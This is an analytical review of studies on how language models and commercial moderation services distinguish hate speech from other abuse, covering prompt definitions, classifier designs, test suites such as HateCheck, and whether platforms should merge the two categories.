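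The chance figure allows a rougher estimate of how much abuse of people the models would miss. Assume that the models rarely call complaints about objects such as cauliflower hateful, that all four wrongly call insults hateful at the same rate *e*, and that the 2.7 errors expected by chance all come from the 127 insults to individuals and non-protected groups. If the errors are spread evenly over those insults, 127*e*⁴ = 2.7 and *e* is 38%. If they come only from the 65 insults to individuals, 65*e*⁴ = 2.7 and *e* is 45%. A typical model would then leave between 62% and 77% of the 127 insults unflagged. On the same sentences, the BERT model trained on Founta's tweets left 57% unflagged and Perspective 74%. The new models are much better at recognising hate speech, but an operator who used this prompt to look for abuse in general would probably miss about as much as with the older systems.

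Wang and Song conclude that the models count more kinds of speech as hate than HateCheck does. The prompt may also have contributed, because it offered only two labels. A model had to either call "She should be killed." hateful or put it in the same class as harmless remarks. Repeating the test with a third label for other abuse would show how much the forced choice matters. The tendency isn't limited to Chinese models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of merely offensive posts as hate in a separate test.

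### Hostility to women as a private matter

The same study also found the opposite error, in which a model treats hate speech as ordinary personal abuse. HateCheck has 421 templates that appear with all seven of its protected groups, and 325 of them are hateful. For each template, Wang and Song compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six. They call the average difference the excess error. Only the name of the group changes within a template, so the rest of the wording can't explain the difference.

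Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It missed the sentence about women in 30 of the 325 templates (9.2%), while its average miss rate for the other groups was below 1%. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and a negligible 0.6 for MiniMax.

The models' stated reasons also differed. Wang and Song searched them for phrases that deny an attack on a group or call the hostility personal, and separately for phrases that mention a protected group or characteristic. They then compared each missed sentence about women with correctly labelled sentences from the same template.

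| Model | Templates where it missed the sentence about women | Reason calls the hostility personal or denies an attack on a group | Same kind of reason for other groups, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hy4** | 30 | 73% | 4% |
| **DeepSeek** | 16 | 56% | 7% |
| **GLM** | 6 | 67% | 6% |

For 22 of Hy4's 30 templates, the reason given for the missed sentence was of this kind, while the reason given for the same sentence about at least one other group cited that group's protected status. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as "strong personal dislike" without dehumanising or violent content, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech because it targeted a protected characteristic. DeepSeek's reason for passing the sentence about women was that it contained no protected target.

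These reasons are weaker evidence than the labels, because a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and the search for set phrases is crude. The reasons do show what a moderator reading the output would see.

Some of the misses are defensible. GLM did not flag a threat to murder "that woman", treating it as exaggerated frustration with one person, but it flagged the same threat against "that trans person". English speakers often say "that woman" because they don't know someone's name, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the characteristic. An annotator looking for evidence that the speaker attacked her *for being* a woman might well have left the threat unflagged too. This defence doesn't work for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed, because the sentence mentions no individual.

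The defence doesn't make the models consistent either. GLM was one of the four that called "She should be killed." hateful, although that sentence also concerns one unnamed person and gives no reason for the hostility. Both sentences would get the same label under a rule that abuse of an individual isn't hate speech, or under a rule that any threat of violence is hate speech.

Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often than average, by 2.9 points, and the reasons it gave tended to treat the hostility as politics. It classed a claim that more immigrants in government "will ruin our country" as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. A model can thus mistake hostility to protected groups for either a private quarrel or an opinion.

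### Does a definition in the prompt move the line?

Wang and Song tested whether a definition would help by adding HateCheck's own, which lists sex, to the prompt and rerunning the 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. The excess misses on women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but barely changed for GLM (1.6 to 1.5).

Wang and Song conclude that the definition leaves the gap intact. The gap narrowed for both models, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.5 for Hy4, and from a drop of 4.1 to a rise of 0.5 for DeepSeek. The definition may therefore have had no effect, or it may have removed nearly half of Hy4's gap or almost all of DeepSeek's. The models' reasons suggest that the underlying problem remained. In 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses on women, and eight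 of DeepSeek's nine, the reason given was still that the hostility was personal or that no group was attacked.

The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. The list mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences that it had caught without the definition, with the explanation that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". This follows the letter of the definition, but HateCheck's labels count immigrants as protected. An operator who copies a legal list into a prompt should expect some models to apply it this literally, so the list needs to name every group the operator means to protect.

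All 2,947 sentences name a protected group, so the experiment can't show whether including a definition in the prompt stops models from labeling insults to individuals or professions as hateful. Other studies have put definitions in their prompts and included such insults.

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model in 2023 on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The prompt gave nearly the same definition as Wang and Song's and asked for "yes" or "no". The model caught almost all the hate speech, but in every language it also labeled much of the abuse of individuals as hateful. On insults to non-protected groups, it did clearly better than chance only in English, scoring close to 50% in French, Italian and Portuguese and below 50% in the other seven languages. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the result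 shows that a definition alone wasn't enough at the time to keep abuse and hate apart.

*SEAHateCheck* repeated this kind of test on 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, using prompts that gave a definition and a list of protected groups for each country. It covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, along with the four languages of an earlier Singaporean suite. It found that models were generally more accurate and more stable on abuse of non-protected targets than on several other tests, both before and after further training on hate speech data. They did much worse on text that quotes or refers to hate speech in order to object to it.

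In most of these languages, each of the three tests on non-protected targets has only about ten checked sentences, so one sentence can move a score by ten points. Tamil has more, with up to 36 about individuals and 42 about non-protected groups, and the models differed greatly on them. The table shows five of the 12 models before any further training. The first column gives their results on one of the suite's hate speech tests, whose sentences describe protected groups in very negative terms.

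| Model | Hateful descriptions flagged | Insults to individuals left unflagged | Insults to non-protected groups left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini** (OpenAI) | 87% | 100% | 96% |
| **DeepSeek chat** | 51% | 90% | 100% |
| **Gemma 9B** (Google) | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** (Google) | 98% | 50% | 65% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** (Meta) | 93% | 10% | 22% |

Given the same definition, only o3-mini separated abuse from hate well. It labelled none of the insults to individuals as hateful, while Gemini labelled half of them as hateful and Llama nearly all. Llama flagged most Tamil text of any kind, including most neutral statements about protected groups, so it was barely applying the definition. DeepSeek did not flag ordinary insults, but it also missed half of the hateful descriptions.

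If o3-mini had been used to detect abuse, it would have missed every insult to an individual. As models get better at following instructions, they will therefore miss more abuse when prompted to detect hate speech.

The Thai part of *SEAHateCheck* may have the same problem as Wang and Song's definition. The suite counts "vulnerable workers" as a protected group in Thailand, but the published Thai prompt lists only religion, ethnicity, gender and sexual identity, disability and age. Models did poorly on vulnerable workers, which the paper attributes to generic training data that doesn't reflect the group's cultural and legal importance. Hy4's result suggests another explanation for some of the Thai errors. A model that applied the prompt literally would label abuse of these workers non-hateful and be marked wrong.

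### Identical sentences about 125 groups

HateCheck has few non-protected groups, and its sentences about them don't match those about protected ones. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built a much larger set that repeats the same sentences for every group. They combined "all" or "some" with 125 groups and about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society", and in most cases added a call to act against the group. This produced 958,500 hostile sentences, 7,668 for each group, plus positive and neutral ones for comparison. The groups include races, religions and sexual orientations, but also poor people, graduate students, one-percenters, animal rights activists and supporters of various ideologies.

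Fasching and Lelkes sent the sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They asked the language models for a score from 1 to 10 and a decision on whether the text needed flagging. They left out a definition to see what each model would treat as hate speech. They had first tried ten prompts, some with definitions, on 1,000 sentences. Each model gave much the same answers whatever the prompt, with an agreement score above 0.9 out of 1, while different models disagreed substantially. Wang and Song likewise found that a definition had only a small effect on the models' treatment of women.

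The table shows average scores for some of the categories on a scale from 0 to 1, across all seven systems. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores varied.

| Category | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexual orientation** | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| **Race** | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| **Religion** | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| **Class** | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| **Education** | 0.557 | 0.311 |
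| **Interest groups** | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Scores were lowest and varied most across the seven systems for groups defined by education, interests or class, which most lists of protected characteristics omit. The systems agreed most about groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. But the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups, so disagreement was normal for protected groups too.

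The comparison between categories overstates the effect of protected status. Judging by the paper's list of groups, five of the eight terms for sexual orientation and about three quarters of the terms for race are slurs, while the education category consists mostly of plain descriptions such as "college students". A slur raises a hate score by itself, so some of the gap between 0.822 and 0.557 must come from the choice of words. The average for occupation, 0.696, is also a poor guide to how the systems would treat artists, because the category has only three terms and the full list contains sex workers but no artists, teachers or police officers.

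A comparison of two groups named without slurs avoids this problem. Christians are on every list of protected groups, whereas "woke people" are at most a political camp. The paper gives these average scores for identical sentences about the two:

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI moderation** | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
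| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| **Perspective** | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| **Mistral moderation** | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's service clearly separated the two groups, as expected given its separate harassment category. Mistral's service gave both groups nearly the maximum score, so in practice it detected hostility to any group. The general language models were in between, scoring the protected group modestly higher. Perspective showed only a small difference because Fasching and Lelkes used its general toxicity score.

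The study has no correct labels, so it can't count errors. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech by protected characteristics such as race and gender, and under that definition a low score for "All graduate students are a plague on society" is right. Yet they describe the lower scores for groups like graduate students as weaker protection. That description fits a system meant to detect abuse, but for a hate speech detector the lower scores are mostly correct. The systems' disagreement about these groups is a problem in either case, because users can't know which of the two tasks a given system performs.

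The services also scored positive sentences differently. Mistral's gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.02 and 0.03. Perspective gave praise of "stupid people" an average of 0.596, presumably because of the adjective. The name of a group can therefore raise a score even when the group is unprotected and the sentence is friendly.

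The study covers only hostility to groups, not insults to individuals. It uses models that their developers have since replaced, and its 1.3 million sentences come from a small stock of phrases.

### Commercial services and their thresholds

Hartmann and colleagues audited OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language service and Amazon Comprehend on four existing datasets. The audit found that all five services relied on identity terms and missed too much implicit hate speech, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. They also too often flagged speech that objects to hate, reclaimed slurs, and harmless content about black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

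The audit covers hate speech against groups, so it does not measure how often the services miss insults to individuals or professions, but it does help predict such misses. A service that depends on group names and openly hostile words has little basis for flagging a post that mocks a colleague in polite language, which contains neither. Coded hate speech poses the same difficulty, and all five services handled it badly, even though their providers sell them partly to detect hate speech.

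Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes show why this matters for the line between hate and abuse. They inferred from the services' answers that OpenAI's service flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, and they found little documentation of how the companies chose these thresholds. OpenAI's average score for hostile sentences about "woke people" was 0.417, just above its threshold, so small changes in wording could decide whether it flags one. Mistral's average was 0.943, far above its threshold.

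Fasching and Lelkes estimated, separately for each group, the score at which each general language model switches from "safe" to "needs flagging". This score varied between groups, and for some slurs it was effectively zero in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so these models flagged nearly every sentence containing those slurs. Applying one cutoff to a language model's scores will therefore produce different decisions from using the model's own yes-or-no answers, even with the same prompt and texts.

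## Can one system catch both kinds of abuse and still tell them apart?

A site that wants to act on all abuse, and to know which of it is hate speech, can use two separate classifiers, one model with several labels, or two questions and a rule that combines the answers. Any of these designs can detect insults to artists without labeling them hate speech, but each makes different kinds of errors.

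### Two classifiers, or one with three labels

With two classifiers, one learns to detect abuse and the other hate speech. Each can use the dataset that suits it and have its own threshold. But nothing keeps their outputs consistent, so the hate speech model may flag a post that the abuse model marks as harmless, which is impossible by definition because hate speech is a form of abuse. A simple fix is to label a post abusive if either model flags it.

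Another fix is to run the hate classifier only on posts that the abuse classifier has flagged. This saves computing time, but the system then misses any hate speech that either classifier misses. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, flagged 62% of the hateful tweets in Founta's dataset. If a second model recognised 90% of the flagged tweets as hateful, the two together would find only 56% of the hateful tweets.

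A single model can instead choose between "hate speech", "other abuse" and "neither". It usually gives the three labels probabilities that add up to 100%, and the software picks the label with the highest one. If a post gets 30% for hate speech, 30% for other abuse and 40% for neither, the software picks "neither", even though the combined probability of abuse is 60%. Adding the two abuse probabilities before deciding whether a post is abusive avoids this. A model can also score each category separately, as OpenAI's moderation service does with hate and harassment.

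Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, trained two relatives of BERT separately on Davidson's tweets, Founta's tweets and HateXplain. They kept each dataset's own labels, which include a class for offensive or abusive language, and tested the models on 285 offensive statements with no link to a group. Models trained on Davidson's tweets labelled only about half of these offensive, and models trained on Founta's about 60%. The HateXplain models mostly failed to label them offensive. Some of the shortfall is excusable, because 100 of the statements come from HateCheck's test of harmless swearing, such as cursing a bad day. Most of the others are insults and threats to individuals.

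Large language models also struggle with a separate class for offensive language. In HateDecide, an evaluation from October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues tested several on HateXplain's three labels (hate, offensive and normal). The best, GPT-6 Sol, had a macro-F1 of 0.604, below the 0.639 of a simple statistical classifier trained on the dataset's own labels. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. Laya, a small model built to choose among fixed answers, labelled 46% of them as hate and 32% as normal. Laya's 32% matters more than Sol's 42% to a site that acts on both hate and offensive language, because the site would still act on an offensive post labelled as hate but would miss one labelled as normal.

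Part of Sol's 42% may come from the instructions in its prompt. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues used Davidson's definition, which lists no protected characteristics. A model that treats contempt for artists as hate speech is therefore arguably following the prompt.

### Two questions and a rule

The remaining design asks whether a text abuses someone, and whether the target is a protected group or a person attacked for belonging to one. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, use two sentences that differ only in their target:

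| Text | Does it abuse someone? | Is that target protected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artists are parasites" | Yes | No | Other abuse |
| "Immigrants are parasites" | Yes | Yes | Hate speech |

A sentence counts as hate speech only if the answers to both questions are "yes" and concern the same target. The sentence about immigrants meets this rule, but the sentence about artists fails the second question. A system that reports only whether a sentence is hate speech would therefore put the sentence about artists in the same class as "The bus was late again." If the system also keeps the answer to the first question, it can report other abuse without a third question.

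Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, built an early version of this design. They used a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another to test whether "That contains hate speech" follows from a post. On its own, this test labeled nearly every insult as hate speech. They then tested statements such as "This text is about women", one for each of HateCheck's seven protected groups. If none of these followed from the post, the system overrode the hate speech label.

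The table converts their percentages into sentence counts. The last column gives the number of sentences that the model flagged and the filter then released, which a two-answer system would label as other abuse.

| HateCheck test | Sentences | Flagged at first | Still flagged after the filter | Released by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abuse of individuals** | 65 | 60 | 14 | 46 |
| **Abuse of non-protected groups** | 62 | 55 | 3 | 52 |
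| **Abuse of objects** | 65 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| **Harmless swearing** | 100 | 57 | 8 | 49 |
| **Hate expressed with a slur** | 144 | 123 | 102 | 21 |
| **Implicit hate** | 140 | 125 | 118 | 7 |

Of the 127 insults to individuals and non-protected groups, 98 (77%) would end up in the right category, 17 would be labeled hate speech and 12 would be missed. That is much better than any of the four systems in the original HateCheck study could do, since each gave only one answer. But of the 199 sentences from these six tests that would be labeled "other abuse", 73 would be complaints about objects or harmless swearing and 28 would be real hate speech.

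The untidiness has two likely causes. First, the initial question was about hate speech, but in a system meant to find all abuse it should be about abuse. Second, the filter checks what a text is about, not whom it attacks. A slur can attack a group without naming it in ordinary words, which probably explains the 21 lost sentences. The filter's seven statements also match HateCheck's seven groups exactly, and no real site could expect such a match. On ETHOS, a set of real comments, Goldzycher and Schneider used broader statements about characteristics such as race and religion. Together with three other corrections, this raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%.

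### HateDecide: does splitting the decision help?

Paschalides and colleagues ran the largest test of the idea, comparing ten systems that included GPT-6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of models that choose among fixed answers. Each system classified the same texts in two ways, with the same definition in the prompt. In the direct version, it gave the verdict itself. In the split version, it answered a separate question for each part of the definition, and a fixed rule combined the answers into a verdict. For HateCheck, HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech comments, the rule required both targeting and abuse. For the Dynamic dataset, the questions covered intent, target and type of conduct, and support for a hateful organisation could count without an identifiable victim.

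On the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the decision significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, splitting helped none of the ten systems and hurt three. The table shows some of the largest and most informative changes.

| System and dataset | Direct | Split | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-2B, Measuring Hate Speech** | 0.220 | 0.578 | 1,255 fewer false positives |
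| **Laya, HateXplain** | 0.733 | 0.775 | Fewer false positives |
| **Jev, Dynamic** | 0.826 | 0.843 | 112 more hateful texts found |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna, Measuring Hate Speech** | 0.691 | 0.627 | Higher recall, lower precision |
| **Laya, Dynamic** | 0.655 | 0.534 | Recall fell from 55% to 28% |
| **Decider, HateCheck** | 0.730 | 0.390 | Recall fell from 76% to 17% |

Qwen3.5-2B gained the most from the split version. When asked for a verdict, it called almost every comment hate speech. The split version corrected 1,255 comments that it had wrongly called hate speech. For 96% of these, about 1,200 comments, the model answered that the comment was abusive but did not target anyone's identity, so a two-answer system would file them as other abuse. However, nobody can check whether those comments were abusive because the dataset has no labels for other abuse, and a model that called almost everything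 hateful may well call almost everything abusive too.

The losses occur because a text counts as hate speech only if every required answer is "yes", so each extra question adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a hateful text. If a model answers each question correctly for 90% of hateful texts, and its errors are independent, it finds 81% of them with two questions and 73% with three. Laya lost about half of its recall on Dynamic, most often because it labeled hateful texts as not intentional.

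Some of these losses would matter less to a site that acts on both categories. Suppose a model recognises "Immigrants are parasites" as abuse but wrongly classifies the target as unprotected. HateDecide counts this as a miss because it scores only the hate verdict. A two-answer system would label the sentence as other abuse, so a moderator would still see it. The system would miss the sentence completely only if it got the abuse question wrong. Paschalides and colleagues don't report how often each question caused a miss, so we can't tell from their figures how much abuse a two-answer system would find.

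The two commercial language models gained nothing significant from the split. Sol's macro-F1 on HateCheck rose only from 0.976 to 0.978 with two questions. On HateXplain both models lost more than five points, because they flagged more hateful posts but also more of the others. The second question raised the cost of Luna and Sol by about 7% on HateCheck, and that of Jev by 64%, to only about five US cents per thousand texts. For strong models, the main benefit is that a reviewer can see which answer decided the verdict. Every model that chooses among fixed answers identified the group in a HateCheck sentence with a macro-F1 above 0.92, but none exceeded 0.70 at deciding whether hateful sentences attacked a group in general or one of its members.

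### Slots and checklists

Calabrese and colleagues divided the decision into smaller parts by turning each rule in the Dynamic dataset's written policy into a set of slots that a program must fill with words from the post. The rule against dehumanisation has slots for a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three. "Artists are parasites" leaves the protected characteristic empty, so it doesn't break the rule. Another slot records whether the author rejects the message, so that people aren't flagged for quoting hate speech to object to it.

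They argue that examples alone can't teach this distinction. Someone who has seen only that "Immigrants are parasites" breaks a rule and "I love artists" doesn't can't tell whether "Artists are parasites" breaks it too. They illustrated the problem by training the same classifier five times with different random starting values. Two of the five versions had an identical F1 of 79.04 on ordinary test posts, but on HateCheck's insults to individuals, one classified 72% correctly and the other 51%. How a model classifies such insults may therefore depend on chance, which the usual F1 score doesn't reveal.

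Annotators marked the relevant words in 3,535 posts to train the slot-filling model. The 900 non-hateful posts include 378 marked derogatory opinions, so insults outside the policy also help to train the model instead of simply being labelled harmless. An operator who later wanted to protect professions could add a rule about the target slot without relabelling everything. But the model was less accurate than the plain classifiers at deciding whether a post broke the policy, with an F1 of 74.84 against about 80. It also sometimes attached an insult to the wrong target when a post mentioned several.

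*xList-Hate*, by Girón and colleagues, replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, including ones about slurs, scapegoating, calls for exclusion and whether the speaker endorses the message. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then choices, then learns from labelled texts which answers matter. Girón and colleagues considered strictly requiring a protected target but decided against it because datasets use different definitions and a fixed rule would impose one of them.

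They report AUC, the chance that a system scores a random hateful text above a random non-hateful one. For models with at least three billion parameters, the checklist beat a direct question in almost every test, often by more than 0.1. This result looks more favourable than HateDecide's, but each checklist question came with an explanation and examples, and the decision tree was trained on labelled texts, while the direct question had neither advantage.

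When the researchers trained on HateXplain with the model Mistral 7B, the checklist scored lower than fine-tuning on HateXplain itself (0.826 versus 0.925). It scored higher on average across four other datasets (0.885 versus 0.862).

As published, the checklist wouldn't catch abuse of artists. Several of its questions presuppose a protected group, so a strict reader would answer "no" to most of them. It would need at least one question about insults to anyone, protected or not, and a decision tree trained on three labels. But if annotators wrongly marked insults to politicians as hateful, the tree can learn to ignore the question about protected targets.

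### Which definition should the questions use?

However a system divides the decision, someone has to decide what the second question means. In their 2022 paper on criteria for hate speech, Khurana and colleagues break that choice into five parts:

1. which groups count as targets;
2. whether dominant groups count;
3. whether it matters who is speaking;
4. what in the text links the abuse to the group, which must be a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur;
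5. which possible consequences count, such as violence, hatred, discrimination or insult.

The fourth part does the most to separate the two kinds of abuse. "They should lock you up!" doesn't refer to a group, so it isn't hate speech, but adding a slur for a protected group would make it hate speech. The fifth part sets the severity. A platform may want a broad definition to keep its users comfortable, while software that supports the police should flag only clearly punishable posts. A single system can apply both definitions to the same posts.

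A model doesn't necessarily follow the definition its training dataset uses. *DefVerify* used these criteria to list what six datasets' definitions cover, then tested models trained on each dataset on HateCheck sentences tagged the same way. The researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition mentions, because the sentences are so plain. Most models fell short on some aspects. Davidson's definition covers violence, hatred and insults to groups, but models trained on his tweets did well only on violence.

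Gaps in the training texts explain some of the failures. Waseem and Hovy's definition covers racism, but the word "black" appears in only 64 of the training tweets, and only 11 of those are labeled racist. The Dynamic dataset excludes hatred of white people, but models trained on it flagged such hatred anyway. Many of its texts containing "white" express white supremacy, so the models had learned to associate the word with hate.

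HateDecide tested the other approach, putting the definition in the prompt. Across 28 comparisons, adding a dataset's definition and descriptions of its labels significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8, worsened it in 8 and made no clear difference in 12. Adding both still changed many individual decisions, up to 28% for one combination of model and dataset. On the Dynamic texts, Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer from wrong to right for 7% of texts and from right to wrong for 14%. Wang and Song likewise found only a small and uncertain effect when they added HateCheck's definition.

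These results don't prove that the models ignore definitions. The *DefVerify* results suggest that labels often depart from the definition, and where they do, a model that follows the definition will be marked wrong. Paschalides and colleagues suggest having people label the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion. Until someone does this, a site should test its own wording on its own posts, including some insults to individuals and professions.

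### Does training on the tests fix the errors?

When a classifier wrongly calls "You make me sick" hate speech, one remedy is to train it on similar sentences with the right label. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that this kind of training also helped with protected groups missing from the training sentences. It did not help with whole classes of tests left out of training, and scores on ordinary tweets fell. The result for the missing classes is an average, so the result for non-protected targets alone may differ.

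The remedy therefore repairs some errors in real tweets and creates others. HateCheck labels all 192 sentences about non-protected targets as non-hateful, so the training also teaches a model not to flag "Artists are parasites to our society". This helps the model find hate speech but makes it worse at finding other abuse, an effect the study wasn't designed to measure. Relabelling the insults to people as "abuse, but no protected target" would avoid the conflict in a system with two outputs, though nobody seems to have tried it.

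Two later studies by the same researchers offer partial remedies. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) found that mixing test sentences with ordinary training data, instead of training on them afterwards, limited the damage. They worked on sentiment, paraphrases and reading comprehension, so the result may not carry over to hate speech. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023), they left the models unchanged and wrote the expected behaviour for each test into the prompt. Average performance fell for models with fewer than a billion parameters and rose for those with three billion or more. The tasks included hate speech detection, but no combination of model and prompting method improved on every task.

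### Should a platform merge the two categories?

The first argument for merging hate speech and other abuse into one category is that it covers more victims. About half of the abuse labels in the Contextual Abuse Dataset concern a person or an affiliation, and a platform that looks only for hate speech does nothing for those targets. Merging also spares moderators from guessing at a motive that the text may not reveal, and it removes a boundary on which annotators and models often disagree.

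Defenders of separate categories can reply that a platform may act on both kinds of abuse without merging the categories. Merging the training labels also doesn't guarantee that a detector will miss fewer victims. The Wikipedia-trained classifier mentioned above, for example, is much better at finding general abuse than hate speech. A merged detector still needs plenty of hate speech in its training data, and someone must check its recall on hate speech separately, which requires separate labels at least in the test set.

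Legal duties favour labelling the two kinds of abuse separately. The UK's Online Safety Act gives adults a right to limit content that abuses people for one of six characteristics, and a general abuse label can't show which posts those are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post, and whether the reason was the law or the platform's own rules. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) offers a partial check on hate labels. It scores a model's explanation partly on whether it names a protected group, using a list that the operator can replace. If a model labels a post as hate but its explanation names no listed group, that is a good reason to look at the post again.

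A separate label for hate speech gives lawyers much less material to examine than a label for all abuse, even though, as someone who favours merging the two could point out, research labels don't settle legality. Much of what a dataset calls hate speech is lawful, and courts disagree about hard cases.

Over-removal is a more serious worry, because some of the harsh things people say about the police, journalists and ministers are legitimate criticism. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law gives extra protection to politicians' contributions to public debate, and that it leaves more room for attacks on a religion than on its followers. If a platform lowers the threshold of a merged detector to catch subtle hate against minorities, it will also remove more angry posts about the government. Defenders of a merged detector can reply that a good definition of abuse already excludes criticism.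 Williams and colleagues' annotators labelled criticism and abuse of politicians separately, although they didn't always agree. But a platform that wants to be more lenient about attacks on politicians than on private individuals has to know who the target is, so it still needs a question about targets.

Merging the two categories can also make statistics misleading. Suppose a platform has 300 hateful posts and 700 other abusive ones in one year, and 400 and 500 the next. The merged total falls by 10% while hate speech rises by a third. Separate categories would show this only if the system sorted posts accurately. Suppose it finds 78% of hate speech and mislabels 42% of other abuse as hate, roughly Sol's rates on HateXplain. It would count 528 hateful posts in the first year and 522 in the second, missing the increase. To report the trend accurately, the platform would need people to label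 a random sample each year so that it could estimate and correct for these errors.

These arguments favour keeping two answers, each with its own threshold, and acting on both. A small forum that deletes both kinds of post could reasonably use one abuse detector, provided it also tests that detector on hate speech. Separate answers matter most where the hate label brings a heavier penalty. Paschalides and colleagues warn that a model's answers to component questions aren't verified reasons for sanctions and shouldn't replace human review and appeal. A user who loses an account for hate speech after calling journalists cowards has a fair complaint, so a person should check the model's answer about the target before the account is closed.
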